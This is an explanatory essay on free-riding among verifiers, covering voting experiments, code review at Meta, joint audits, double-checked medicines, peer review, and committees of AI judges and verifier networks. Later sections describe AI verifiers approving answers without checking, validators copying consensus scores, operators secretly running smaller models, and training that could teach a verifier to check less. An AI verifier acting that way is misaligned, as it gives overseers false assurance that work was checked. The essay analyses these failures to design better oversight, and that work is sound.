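*Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017) let members abstain throughout and compared majority rule with a form of unanimity rule. Under the unanimity rule, one of the two answers was the default, and it won unless at least one member voted for the alternative and nobody voted for the default. The participants were students at a university in Mexico City, again in groups of three or seven. Checks were right two thirds of the time. Each member drew a private cost of checking between 1 and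 100 points in every round, and a correct decision earned each member 1,000 points.

| Rule | Members who buy, groups of 3 | Members who buy, groups of 7 | Group is right, groups of 3 | Group is right, groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, everyone must vote | 47% | 38% | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Cologne, members may abstain | 35% | 27% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Mexico City, majority | 33% | 33% | 60% | 63% |
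| Mexico City, unanimity | 27% | 27% | 56% | 56% |

Group size again had little effect on how often each person bought a check. The differences in Cologne weren't statistically significant, and in Mexico City the rates were the same to the nearest percentage point, although the theory predicted a fall from 56% to 39% under majority rule. Larger groups therefore bought more checks in total, almost twice as many in Cologne, but their decisions were hardly more accurate.

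All eight sets of results are worse than one person could have achieved by buying a check and deciding alone, which is 75% in Cologne and about 67% in Mexico City. A person deciding alone would have had good reason to buy a check in both experiments. But in Pittsburgh, where a single check was right 70% of the time, the larger groups of seven and thirteen did better than that.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from uninformed votes. When members in Cologne could abstain, those who hadn't bought a check still voted about 40% of the time. When Großer and Seebauer recalculated the results without those votes, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points in groups of three and 8.4 in groups of seven. In Mexico City, uninformed members voted even more often under majority rule, 76% of the time in groups of three and 61% in groups of seven. A chair who excuses some members from checking therefore can't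 count on them to abstain.

Großer and Seebauer suggest that some people don't realise a guess can do harm, while others vote because abstaining would reveal that they hadn't checked. Reviewers have the second reason to approve work they haven't read, as long as nobody can tell from an approval whether they read it.

Elbittar and colleagues argue that many participants acted on hunches. Someone with a feeling that the jar is red sees no need to pay for a ball, and votes red. In their model, such people make up an estimated 41% to 45% of participants in three of the four treatments and 10% in the fourth, and everyone also makes random mistakes a little under a quarter of the time. In groups of three under majority rule, only 33% bought a ball, compared with a predicted 56%. Mistakes alone wouldn't explain this gap, because random choices would pull the prediction towards 50%. Adding hunches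 lowers the prediction to 45%, about halfway to the observed 33%.

In an earlier draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues also fitted the hunch model to the Pittsburgh data. It fitted the treatments with noisy checks better than a model with noise alone, but not as well as one with noise and risk aversion. The experiments don't show which account is right, and different accounts may well be right for different participants.

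There is some direct evidence that people pay attention to how much their vote matters. In the Cologne experiment, when voting was compulsory, participants were less likely to buy a check after a round in which the others' votes had favoured the right answer by a wide margin. They should do this if they expect the next vote to be equally lopsided.

### When members see each other's evidence

In *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when members learn about each other's checks before they vote. The 315 participants, all students in Birmingham, made decisions alone, then in groups of three, then in groups of nine. Each participant received evidence from either a free check, which was right 51%, 60% or 80% of the time depending on the round, or a check that cost £3 and was right 90% of the time. A correct decision paid each member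 £10, but only one randomly chosen round counted for payment.

Participants in the baseline condition knew nothing about the others' checks. In a second condition they saw which check each of the others had chosen, and in a third they also saw the results. In the fourth, participants decided what to tell the others and could lie.

Accuracy and earnings did not change significantly when members could see only which checks the others had chosen. In the two conditions where members could also learn the results, groups were right significantly more often, and participants earned 16 to 17% more than in the baseline. Participants could lie but rarely did. Someone who had taken the free check claimed to have taken the expensive one only seven times.

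These gains don't necessarily mean that people free-rode less. In the conditions with less information, many members with weak evidence abstained, so the group lost what they knew. Sharing results would therefore help even if nobody bought a better check. Apache Cordova, for example, asks people who approve a release to list what they did, and the experiment suggests that such a list will help more if it includes what they found.

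Members can also gather evidence one piece at a time and stop when they have enough. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, compared this with fixing the amount in advance, for individuals and groups. Participants who had to fix the amount gathered too much, which resembles the excess purchases in the larger Pittsburgh groups. Gathering evidence step by step left participants better off overall, although their decisions became less accurate over time. Groups deciding by majority were especially hasty and inaccurate, and the step-by-step method helped most under unanimity. In Mexico City, where everyone made a single private choice about whether to check, unanimity did worse than majority rule, so the better voting rule may depend on how a committee collects its evidence.

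### From students to working committees

The stakes were small, so these experiments provide limited evidence about checks that take a lot of time or money. A student who wasted 4 cents on a ball might not waste an afternoon compiling a release. People in Pittsburgh did respond to the price of a check, and working verifiers would presumably respond to a large demand on their time too. The students also knew exactly what a check would cost and how accurate it would be, whereas a reviewer often finds out how long a change takes to read only by reading it.

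Paying for a ball is also an all-or-nothing choice, and the check works equally well whoever buys it. Reviewers can skim, but these experiments couldn't detect whether people in large committees mostly respond by reading less carefully rather than not reading at all.

Experience may also matter. Purchases declined over the 30 rounds in every Cologne treatment, and the regression on the Pittsburgh data showed a small decline over 25 rounds. A committee that votes every week for years could end up closer to the theory than students do in an hour. But the Pittsburgh participants learned after each round whether the group had been right and how many members had bought a check. Reviewers may not discover a missed bug for months, which gives them less chance to learn either that free-riding benefits them or that too many of them are doing it.

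Other features of the experiments could have made the students less diligent than real verifiers would be. The Pittsburgh instructions avoided mentioning voting or juries so as not to trigger a sense of civic duty. The groups were anonymous and changed every round, whereas colleagues who work together have reputations to protect. Members may also take more care over a vote they asked for. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Mechtenberg and Tyran in which participants acquired more information when they could petition for a vote than when the experimenters imposed one.

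The biggest difference is what happens to votes cast without a check. In all these experiments, both answers were equally likely at the start, and uninformed votes under majority rule split fairly evenly between them. Only the unanimity treatments in Mexico City had a default answer, which won if even one member voted for it. In groups of seven, 20% of uninformed members did so. If members acted independently, about two thirds of those groups had at least one uninformed vote that was enough to decide the result.

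None of the experiments tested a committee that approves by default under majority rule, where the theory predicts that unread approval can become universal. Such a committee would do much worse than the Pittsburgh students even if its reviewers checked as often. Suppose thirteen reviewers each check 46% of changes with 70% accuracy, as students did in the largest groups, but approve everything they haven't checked. Each would vote against a defective change only 32% of the time, and the committee would reject about 9% of defective changes. With the same amount of checking, the student groups were right 76% of the time because their guesses largely cancelled out.

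## What happens among human reviewers, auditors and double-checkers?

People at work often check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. The studies mostly show people leaving work to each other. Because hardly any of the workplaces studied decide by majority, there is little evidence about how people respond to a small chance of casting the deciding vote.

| Setting | Who bears the cost of checking | A member's stake | What happens by default | What settles the outcome |
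|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review at Meta | Reviewers, in working time | Failures in shared products, reputation | The change waits | One acceptance is enough |
| Joint audit | Each audit firm, in staff time | Lawsuits, reputation | Both firms sign | Both signatures on one report |
| Double-checking medicines | Two nurses, in time on the ward | Harm to a patient, discipline | The second nurse agrees | Either nurse can stop the dose |
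| Scientific peer review | Reviewers, usually unpaid | Standing with the editor, interest in the field | The editor invites someone else | The editor decides |

The FDA's advisory committees come closer to majority rule, but their records show how members voted, not how much they read.

### When one objection is enough

Suppose Ana and Ben both review a change and either of them can block it. Ana's check matters whenever Ben misses a defect, so the less he reads, the more reason she has to read. On a majority committee where few members read, each member has less reason to read when the others read less.

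In the defect model with the earlier values, a check costs 1, finds 90% of defects, and is worth 4.5 to a sole reviewer. If Ben scrutinises a share r of changes, he misses a defect with probability 1 − 0.9r, so Ana's check is worth 4.5 × (1 − 0.9r). This equals its cost when r is 0.864. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of them therefore reads about 86% of changes and misses 22% of defects. Both miss the same defect 4.9% of the time, so together they catch 95% of defects despite free-riding on each other, compared with 90% for one person working alone.

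If Ana and Ben both approve everything unread, either could gain by starting to read. So when two people who can each stop an item both let it through, a low chance of casting the deciding vote can't be the reason. Each may overestimate how much the other checks, or there may be another cause.

Reviewers also approve work unread for reasons other than free-riding. A tired reviewer skims late in a shift, and an overloaded one skims because forty other changes are waiting. Both would skim just as much if nobody else were reviewing. A deferential reviewer approves because a more senior colleague already has. With diffusion of responsibility, people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead, even if their own action would certainly make a difference.

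Making someone the sole reviewer helps to separate free-riding from fatigue and workload, but not from deference or diffusion of responsibility, which also disappear when nobody else is there. To separate those, a researcher would have to keep the group the same and change the voting rule, for example from a majority vote to a single veto. Free-riders would respond to the new rule, while people who feel less responsible in a group would behave much as before. None of the workplace studies described here did this.

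### The bystander effect

The bystander effect is people's reluctance to act when others could. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One speaker, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person could hear it, and 31% among those who thought four others could.

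Bystanders' reluctance to act does far more damage when a majority must act than when one person is enough. If five bystanders each act with probability 0.31, independently, at least one of them acts 84% of the time, about the same as for a student alone, so the victim may be no worse off. If three of the five had to act, as on a majority committee, the victim would get help only 18% of the time.

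Fatigue and workload can't explain these results, because the students differed only in how many others they thought were listening. Free-riding is harder to exclude, since a student who expects someone else to call for help can avoid the effort of doing so. Darley and Latané thought indifference was an unlikely explanation because many students who hadn't reported the seizure were visibly upset.

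### Asking a team or a person to review code

At Meta, the author of a code change can ask a whole team to review it, and one acceptance is enough to ship it. Rigby and colleagues suspected that when only a team is asked, each member waits for another to start. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports their randomised experiment with about 12,500 authors, which compared team-only requests with requests to one named reviewer. Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, while the time people spent viewing them stayed the same.

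Authors were randomly assigned to get a named reviewer or not, so differences in workload or fatigue between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. The result fits the bystander effect, but it also fits ordinary free-riding, because a named person who does nothing is easier to blame. Reviewers might also notice a personal request sooner than one sent to a team. Naming someone made reviews finish sooner, but reviewers didn't spend longer looking at the code. The experiment measured delay, so it can't show whether reviewers missed fewer defects.

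Another experiment at Meta tested adding a reviewer to the riskiest code changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, used an AI model to estimate how likely each change was to cause a production incident. They took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned about half to a new procedure, in which software named an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to ship a change without resolving the risk. Authors could still ship it by giving a reason.

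Under the new procedure, reviewers left 6.2% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of rejections didn't change significantly. Total viewing time rose by only about 1%, surprisingly little given the extra reviewer. The other reviewers may have read less because they knew an expert was coming, which would be free-riding, or the extra reviewer may have barely looked.

Another explanation is that many of these "additional" reviewers would probably have been involved anyway. In tests on past reviews, the software's first choice was the person who had actually done the review 41% of the time. Some authors also reworked their changes until the risk score fell and they no longer needed the extra approval. Paraspatki and colleagues report only combined effects, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities, or distinguish the effect of the extra reviewer from that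 of the warning.

A second experiment, on 5,372 changes, kept the procedure and altered only how the software chose the reviewer. Choosing people with more relevant recent experience raised viewing time by 10.8% but didn't significantly change the total number of comments. The comparison is loose because the two experiments covered different sets of changes, but better-matched reviewers seem to have added more viewing time than the procedure itself did. If so, some apparent free-riding in code review may be people avoiding code they don't know well.

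Neither experiment counted the defects that reached users. In the first, 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, but the threshold comes from the same AI model that triggers the warning. An author can lower the model's risk score by making the change safer, or perhaps by making edits that lower the score without reducing the risk.

### Two audit firms, one report

In a joint audit, two firms audit the same company and sign a single report. Each pays its own staff and can face lawsuits or lose its reputation if the accounts turn out to be wrong. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. Denmark required them from 1930 until 2005.

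In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Deng, Lu and colleagues developed the first theoretical model of free-riding between joint auditors. In the model, a big firm can gather precise evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the loss from a misstatement. Two big firms together gather evidence as precise as one big firm alone, and charge lower fees. A big firm paired with a small one gathers less precise evidence than a big firm alone.

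A simplified calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose each unit of precision reduces the auditors' expected losses by 100. At p units, the marginal cost of precision is 10p for a big firm and 20p for a small firm. Each firm adds precision until its marginal cost equals its own share of the 100.

- One big firm bears the whole loss, so it stops when 10p = 100, at 10 units.
- Two big firms bear 50 each and stop at 5 units each, which again makes 10. The total cost halves from 500 to 250, because neither firm reaches the expensive later units.
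- If a big firm bears 70 and a small one 30, they stop at 7 and 1.5 units, or 8.5 in total.

When two firms share both the loss and the work, each has less incentive to work, but its last unit of work also costs less because it does only part of the total. If the firms are equal, these effects cancel. If they are unequal, part of the loss falls on a firm that gets less precision for its money. Each firm also has a reason to do less when the other does more if extra precision becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates.

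Most studies of actual audits find no difference in quality between joint audits and audits by a single firm. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021) reviewed these studies for the Dutch finance ministry. Lesage and colleagues found no effect when they compared Danish companies before and after the country dropped its joint-audit requirement, using data from 2002 to 2010. André and colleagues also found none when they compared France with Italy and the United Kingdom. The exceptions were a Swedish study of companies that had joint audits voluntarily and a study of only 32 Egyptian companies.

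The model of Deng and colleagues predicts no difference in quality between an audit by one big firm and a joint audit by two, so finding no difference doesn't rule out free-riding. Pairing a big firm with a small one is a better test, because the model predicts worse evidence in that case. In Denmark, Holm and Thinggaard found no difference in quality between audits by a single big firm and joint audits by any type of pair, which counts somewhat against the model.

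These studies also measure audit quality indirectly, mostly through abnormal accruals, which are the accounting adjustments in a company's reported profit that its normal business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers manipulated the figures and the auditors let them. But they describe the client's accounts, so they can't show what each auditor read.

How firms divide the work should matter if they free-ride. According to H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, French regulators have seen joint audits in which one firm did too large a share, and Danish law had no specific rule for sharing the work. *Joint Audits* (2018), a study of the French market, finds that more even splits went with lower quality and higher fees, although one might expect them to improve quality. Perhaps a firm that does most of the work takes more care because it knows that nobody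 else will catch its mistakes. But the split may not cause the difference in quality, because companies and auditors negotiate it, and a complicated company may both need two fully involved firms and have worse accounts.

More recent evidence favours joint audits. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) found that, in a large sample of European companies, French companies paid higher fees and had lower audit risk. They interpret the higher fees as payment for more effort, which is the opposite of free-riding. That is plausible, but the fees could also be higher because two firms have to coordinate and each may charge extra for the risk that the other makes a mistake.

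*Who's Watching?* (Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander, 2019) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating a cause. In it, 47 senior auditors and partners from a large firm judged whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, some expected a review inside their own firm, and some expected no review. The auditors in the joint audit were the least sceptical, although Hoos and colleagues found no difference in how the three groups reached their judgements.

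Workload is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had the same task. Free-riding on effort isn't a good explanation either, because a free-rider should do less work, and these auditors seem to have worked in the same way and then judged more leniently. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report the suggestion that a joint audit divides accountability between two firms, which is diffusion of responsibility. The experiment had about sixteen people in each group, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

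### Double-checking medicines and circuit boards

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Either nurse can stop the dose, so a second check could be useful even if the first nurse is usually right. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen studies and found too little evidence to say that two checks prevent more errors than one.

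Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses almost always did one. But in 92.5% of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got two independent checks.

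For doses that required a double-check, errors weren't significantly rarer when nurses did one. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where a double-check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful anyway.

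Free-riding would save the second nurse time, but the nurses mostly put in the time, and each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. However, the second nurse learned the answer before she could work it out herself. That looks more like deference, or just a poor procedure, than free-riding, and it would remain even if both nurses cared deeply about the result. A record of completed checks isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

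Laboratory studies of inspection can separate the effect of having a partner from fatigue and workload by comparing the same task with and without a partner. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system checked it less often than people who did it alone.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected and marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people who worked alone found 4.2 on average, and people who worked after the robot found 3.3.

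Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their effort as high. The second group apparently paid less attention while looking, which a measure like Meta's viewing time would not detect. Trust in a reliable partner or a feeling of shared responsibility would produce this result. A calculated decision to save effort seems less likely, because few people trying to save effort would still spend the time searching.

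Two less attentive inspectors can still find more defects than one attentive inspector. Suppose one person working alone finds 4.2 of 5 defects, or 84%. If two people each found only 3.3 of 5, or 66%, and their misses were independent, together they would find 88%. They would do better than the single inspector as long as each found more than 60%. This calculation doesn't apply when the second inspector looks mainly where the first has pointed, because they then tend to miss the same defects.

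### Peer review, where an editor decides

Scientific reviewers advise an editor, who can overrule all of them. A reviewer's report can matter without breaking a tie, for instance by describing an error nobody else noticed, so the pivot formula doesn't apply. Reviewers can still free-ride on each other if they expect another reviewer to catch the errors. They also have many other reasons to read less.

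Workload may explain why reviewers are declining more invitations. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites data from a large submission system in which the share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, which implies slightly more acceptances in total, so scientists may be reviewing as much as ever. The figures don't show how carefully anyone read the papers they agreed to review.

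*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the extreme case, in which checking falls even if no reviewer shirks. The model divides the time needed to check every claim by the time available. If 1,000 claims arrive each month, each takes 5 hours to check, and reviewers have 4,000 hours, the ratio is 1.25 and reviewers can check at most 80% of claims. If AI helps authors produce twice as many claims, that limit falls to 40%. Reviewers judge the rest by superficial signs of quality.

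*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead models how workload changes what reviewers choose to do. Suppose a superficial review saves 2 units of effort for each unit of workload, and a reviewer values the accuracy of careful work at 10 units. She reviews carefully when the workload is below 5 and superficially when it is above 5, partly because the value of accuracy stays at 10 however much work there is. Superficial reviewing rewards papers designed to look acceptable, and if these are quick to produce, more of them arrive and the workload grows. This feedback between authors and reviewers creates a tipping point, as in the defect model, but it doesn't depend on reviewers expecting to be outvoted.

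These numbers are only illustrations. For scale, Liu and colleagues report that ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 per paper.

AI can also make it easier to submit a report without reading the paper. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) studies this in a model where reviewers are free to decline. Accepting an invitation is a nuisance worth, say, −3. A report that looks competent earns the reviewer 10 in standing with the editor, and the effort of reading the paper subtracts between 0 and 10, depending on the person. AI capability, γ, is the share of the 10 that an AI-written report earns.

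If γ is below 0.3, an AI report pays less than 3, which doesn't make up for the nuisance. Only people whose reading cost is at most 7 accept, and all of them read. Once γ reaches 0.3, everyone else also accepts and submits AI reports. If reading costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the share of reports based on reading drops at once from 100% to 70%.

At that point the same people are reading as before, but their reports now arrive mixed with others that contain no information. As AI improves further, some of them stop reading. A reviewer reads only if it takes less effort than the 10 × (1 − γ) of standing she would lose by submitting an AI report, so when γ is 0.6, only 40% still read.

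A reviewer who submits an AI-written report would do so even if she were the only reviewer, because her reward depends on how the report looks and not on whether the editor decides correctly.

Few studies measure reading directly. Hakobyan cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, who estimated from word patterns that AI had written or altered a meaningful fraction of recent reviews at AI conferences. Reviewers who seemed to use AI also took less part in the discussion after authors replied to their reviews. This is one of the few signs of lower effort that doesn't depend on the review's text. It doesn't prove that AI caused the lower effort, because reviewers short of time are probably more likely both to use AI and to skip the discussion.

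## Do committees of AI verifiers free-ride?

Whether AI verifiers free-ride depends mostly on who pays for the check. If separate operators run the verifiers and each pays for its own computing, an operator who skips a check keeps the money, and the argument about human committees applies directly. If one owner runs the panel, the individual judges save nothing by skipping. A better-documented weakness of such panels is that the judges make the same mistakes. Training could still teach a judge to check less, but there is little evidence so far that this happens on voting panels.

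### When each operator pays for its own checks

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that sells answers from AI models run by strangers. A provider runs the model and posts the answer. Verifiers then have a limited time to rerun the computation and challenge a wrong answer. Conway and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-3.5 at about $0.001 per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), half of what OpenAI charged for the service. A verifier that approves a million 1,000-token answers without rerunning them saves about $1,000.

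*VeriLLM* (2025), a similar design, lists free-riding among the attacks it must withstand. In this attack, a verifier skips the computation, posts an acceptance and relies on the other verifiers being honest to collect its reward.

### The verifier's dilemma

A verifier in such a network can have a reason to skip the check even if its vote always decides the outcome. If the verifiers check so reliably that no provider dares to cheat, every check finds nothing, so a verifier might as well approve without checking. But once the verifiers stop checking, providers can cheat safely. *It Takes Two* (2024) traces this problem, called the verifier's dilemma, to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues. The problem arose in blockchains, shared records that many separate operators maintain.

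In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this formally for a setting where a provider trains an AI model and one or more verifiers report success or failure. If an honest check costs anything, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the provider and the verifiers are all certain to be honest.

The reason is that an honest verifier always reports success when the provider is honest, and a lazy verifier can send the same report without checking. Payments can depend only on the reports and on what the provider did, which are the same in both cases, so the lazy verifier receives the same payment and avoids the work. Fining verifiers for false reports makes no difference, because the lazy verifier's report is true.

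A bounty for each cheat found helps only if cheating is common enough. In the basic design of Zhao and colleagues, training runs in stages, and a verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stages to see whether the results match. Suppose repeating one stage costs 10 and finding a cheat pays 500 more than reporting success. If fewer than 2% of providers cheat, the verifier earns more by skipping the work, because 2% of 500 is 10. A larger bounty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

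The theorem leaves room for equilibria in which providers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check. Conway and colleagues calculate one for a single verifier. A check costs C and earns a reward R if the provider cheated, while a verifier that doesn't check loses L if the provider cheated. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the provider cheats with probability at least

C/(R + L).

The provider gains B from a cheat that succeeds, loses a deposit S if a verifier catches it, and spends C if it computes the answer honestly. It is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the detection rate is

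(B + C)/(B + S).

The theorem as printed has R + S in the second denominator, but its proof and the payoffs both give B + S. For example, suppose C = 1, L = 100, B = 10 and S = 100, with no reward for catching a cheat. The provider then cheats 1% of the time and the verifier checks 10% of the time, so 90% of attempts to cheat succeed.

### Rare cheating on a majority committee

Rare cheating and a low chance of casting the deciding vote are separate reasons to skip a check, and their effects multiply. In the defect model, checking is worthwhile if d × L × s × P is at least c. Rare cheating makes d small, and a large majority-vote committee makes P small. If L is 100 and a check costs 1 and finds 90% of defects, a sole verifier should check as long as at least 1.1% of items are defective. The threshold is at least 3.6% on a committee of seven and at least 4.9% on a committee of thirteen. The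 committee thresholds are usually higher in practice, because these figures assume that the other members check at the rate that gives each vote the most influence.

In a software project, d never falls to zero, because authors make honest mistakes however carefully the reviewers read. A provider that cheats on purpose can adjust how often it cheats to how much the verifiers check. Suppose seven verifiers with perfect checks decide by majority in the example above. Each has to check about 28% of answers for the committee to reach the 10% detection rate that makes the provider indifferent. A verifier's pivot probability on false answers is then 0.16, so checking is worth its cost only if the provider cheats about 6% of the time instead of 1%.

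On a majority committee, it is also still an equilibrium for every member to approve without checking, and the provider then always cheats. A sole verifier who expected the provider to always cheat would check every time.

The network that Conway and colleagues propose avoids this second problem because one correct challenge is enough to overturn an answer. With seven verifiers who could each overturn an answer alone, the provider in the example would cheat only about 1.1% of the time. Conway and colleagues also calculate that if each of ten verifiers has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. However, that calculation assumes the verifiers fail independently, and the dilemma gives all ten the same reason to stop checking at the same time.

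### Copying the consensus

An operator can also avoid doing a check by copying someone else's verdict. In the Bittensor network, operators called miners do AI work and others, called validators, score it. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), validators and their backers share 41% of the tokens the network pays out. Validators earn more if their scores stay close to the consensus over time. Each validator's influence on the consensus depends on how many tokens back it. If a validator scores a miner above the consensus, the network cuts off the excess and applies a penalty.

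A validator that recognises good work before the others do can therefore lose money by scoring it accurately, while one that copies the others' scores gets paid without assessing anything. If six of seven validators copied the seventh, the committee would be as accurate as the seventh alone.

The payment rule gives validators a reason to copy each other's scores, but it doesn't show how many do. Scores that follow another validator's after a short delay and repeat its mistakes would be better evidence of copying. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since validators who assess the work competently should also agree.

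### Panels with a single owner

A company that uses seven AI models to grade answers pays for all seven and receives the whole benefit of a correct verdict. The models have no money of their own to save. If the panel is too large, the owner wastes money, but no judge gains by leaving the work to another. (A private cost returns if the owner buys verdicts from outside operators, who could secretly run a smaller model than they promised.)

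The votes can still contain much less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models were right about 68% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

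To measure the overlap, Kohli uses the effective number of independent votes,

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, the panel has k effective votes, and if φ is 1, it has one. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges carried the information of 2.18 independent ones. More judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

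Free-riding is a poor explanation for this. Each judge labelled the items separately, under a standard prompt, so it could not rely on the others. A human free-rider might well start reading the items if made the sole judge, but giving one of these judges that role wouldn't remove its errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat less overlap in a panel of ten judges, made up of five openly available models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, and the ten judges provided as much information as 3.51 independent judges would.

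More accurate judges were not more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. They were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the panel had only 1.41 effective independent votes. Its majority was still right on 93.3% of items, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models that had 3.83 effective votes. The effective number measures how much the votes overlap, so an owner also needs to know how accurate the judges are.

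Shared errors set a limit on what even an enormous panel can achieve. In Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each judge's assessment combines an influence that all judges share with one of its own. The individual influences average out as the panel grows, but the shared one stays. The error rate of an infinitely large majority is then

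Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying assessments, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This ρ is a different measure from Kohli's φ, and is usually higher for the same votes.)

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including code review. For openly available models from different families, the correlation ρ averaged about 0.6. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, an infinitely large panel with that correlation is still wrong about 14% of the time. Asking one model the same question several times barely helped, because the typical correlation between its answers was close to 1.

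### Spending extra checks on close votes

Shared errors made the seven judges in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* less likely to cast the deciding vote. Their individual accuracy ranged from 58.5% to 87.2%. If they had voted independently with those accuracies, they would have split four to three on about 25% of items, and the majority would have been right on about 92%. They actually split four to three on 16.2%, and the majority was right on 82.4%.

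The AI judges don't appear to approve solutions without checking them. They graded 3,241 AI-written solutions to programming problems. On average, a judge rejected 30% of the solutions, although only about 20% failed any of the tests.

Changing one vote can alter the result only when the split is four to three, so an owner with a limited budget might run an extra check on those items alone. In the paper's trial of this approach, the check ran a fifth of each problem's tests, and its result replaced one judge's vote.

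| Method | Share of solutions tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of seven judges | 0% | 82.4% |
| Test a random selection | 16.2% | 82.7% |
| Test close votes, replace a random judge | 16.2% | 84.3% |
| Test close votes, replace a judge on the majority side | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge, no panel | 0% | 87.2% |
| Tests alone, no panel | 100% | 87.6% |

If an owner has to keep the panel, testing the close votes is much better than testing at random. The panel was wrong on 38% of close votes and 14% of the rest. But the rest were far more numerous and contained 370 of the panel's 569 errors. Even a perfect check used only on close votes would have left those 370 errors, for an accuracy of 88.6%, one percentage point better than the partial tests achieved without any judges.

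Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The tests took 49 milliseconds per solution, compared with 5.72 seconds for one judge, so there was no reason to limit their use. The full set of tests also defined which solutions counted as correct, so the partial tests could miss a defect but never reject a correct solution, whereas another kind of check might do both.

If shared errors are severe enough, close votes are the wrong ones to check. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) model nine judges who are each wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In one case out of ten, misleading evidence raises every judge's error rate. An additional check is wrong only 2% of the time, but the owner can check only about a quarter of the verdicts.

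- If the misleading evidence raises the error rate to 80%, checking votes of five to four and six to three reduces the panel's errors from 11.6% to 7.9%. Checking at random reduces them to 9.1%.
- If it raises the error rate to 90%, checking the close votes leaves 10.0% of verdicts wrong and checking at random leaves 9.4%. Checking unanimous verdicts first leaves only 6.7%.

The reversal happens because unanimous verdicts become less trustworthy. In the second case, all nine judges are right in 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or 12.1%, of cases and all wrong in 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%, so about one unanimous verdict in four is wrong. The real panels were less extreme. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and the seven judges of code made more errors the closer the vote was. An owner can tell which situation applies by measuring the error rate at each vote margin on a sample with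 known answers.

### Can training teach a verifier to free-ride?

Training can produce something similar to free-riding even if a judge model has no reason of its own to avoid effort. Suppose a developer trains a verifier with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewards it only when the majority is right. The verifier's accuracy affects the reward only when its vote is decisive, so the training signal for becoming more accurate is multiplied by the probability of a decisive vote, called the pivot probability. With independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the signal on a panel of seven is 18.5% of what it would be for a verifier deciding alone, and on a panel of thirteen it is 7.9%.

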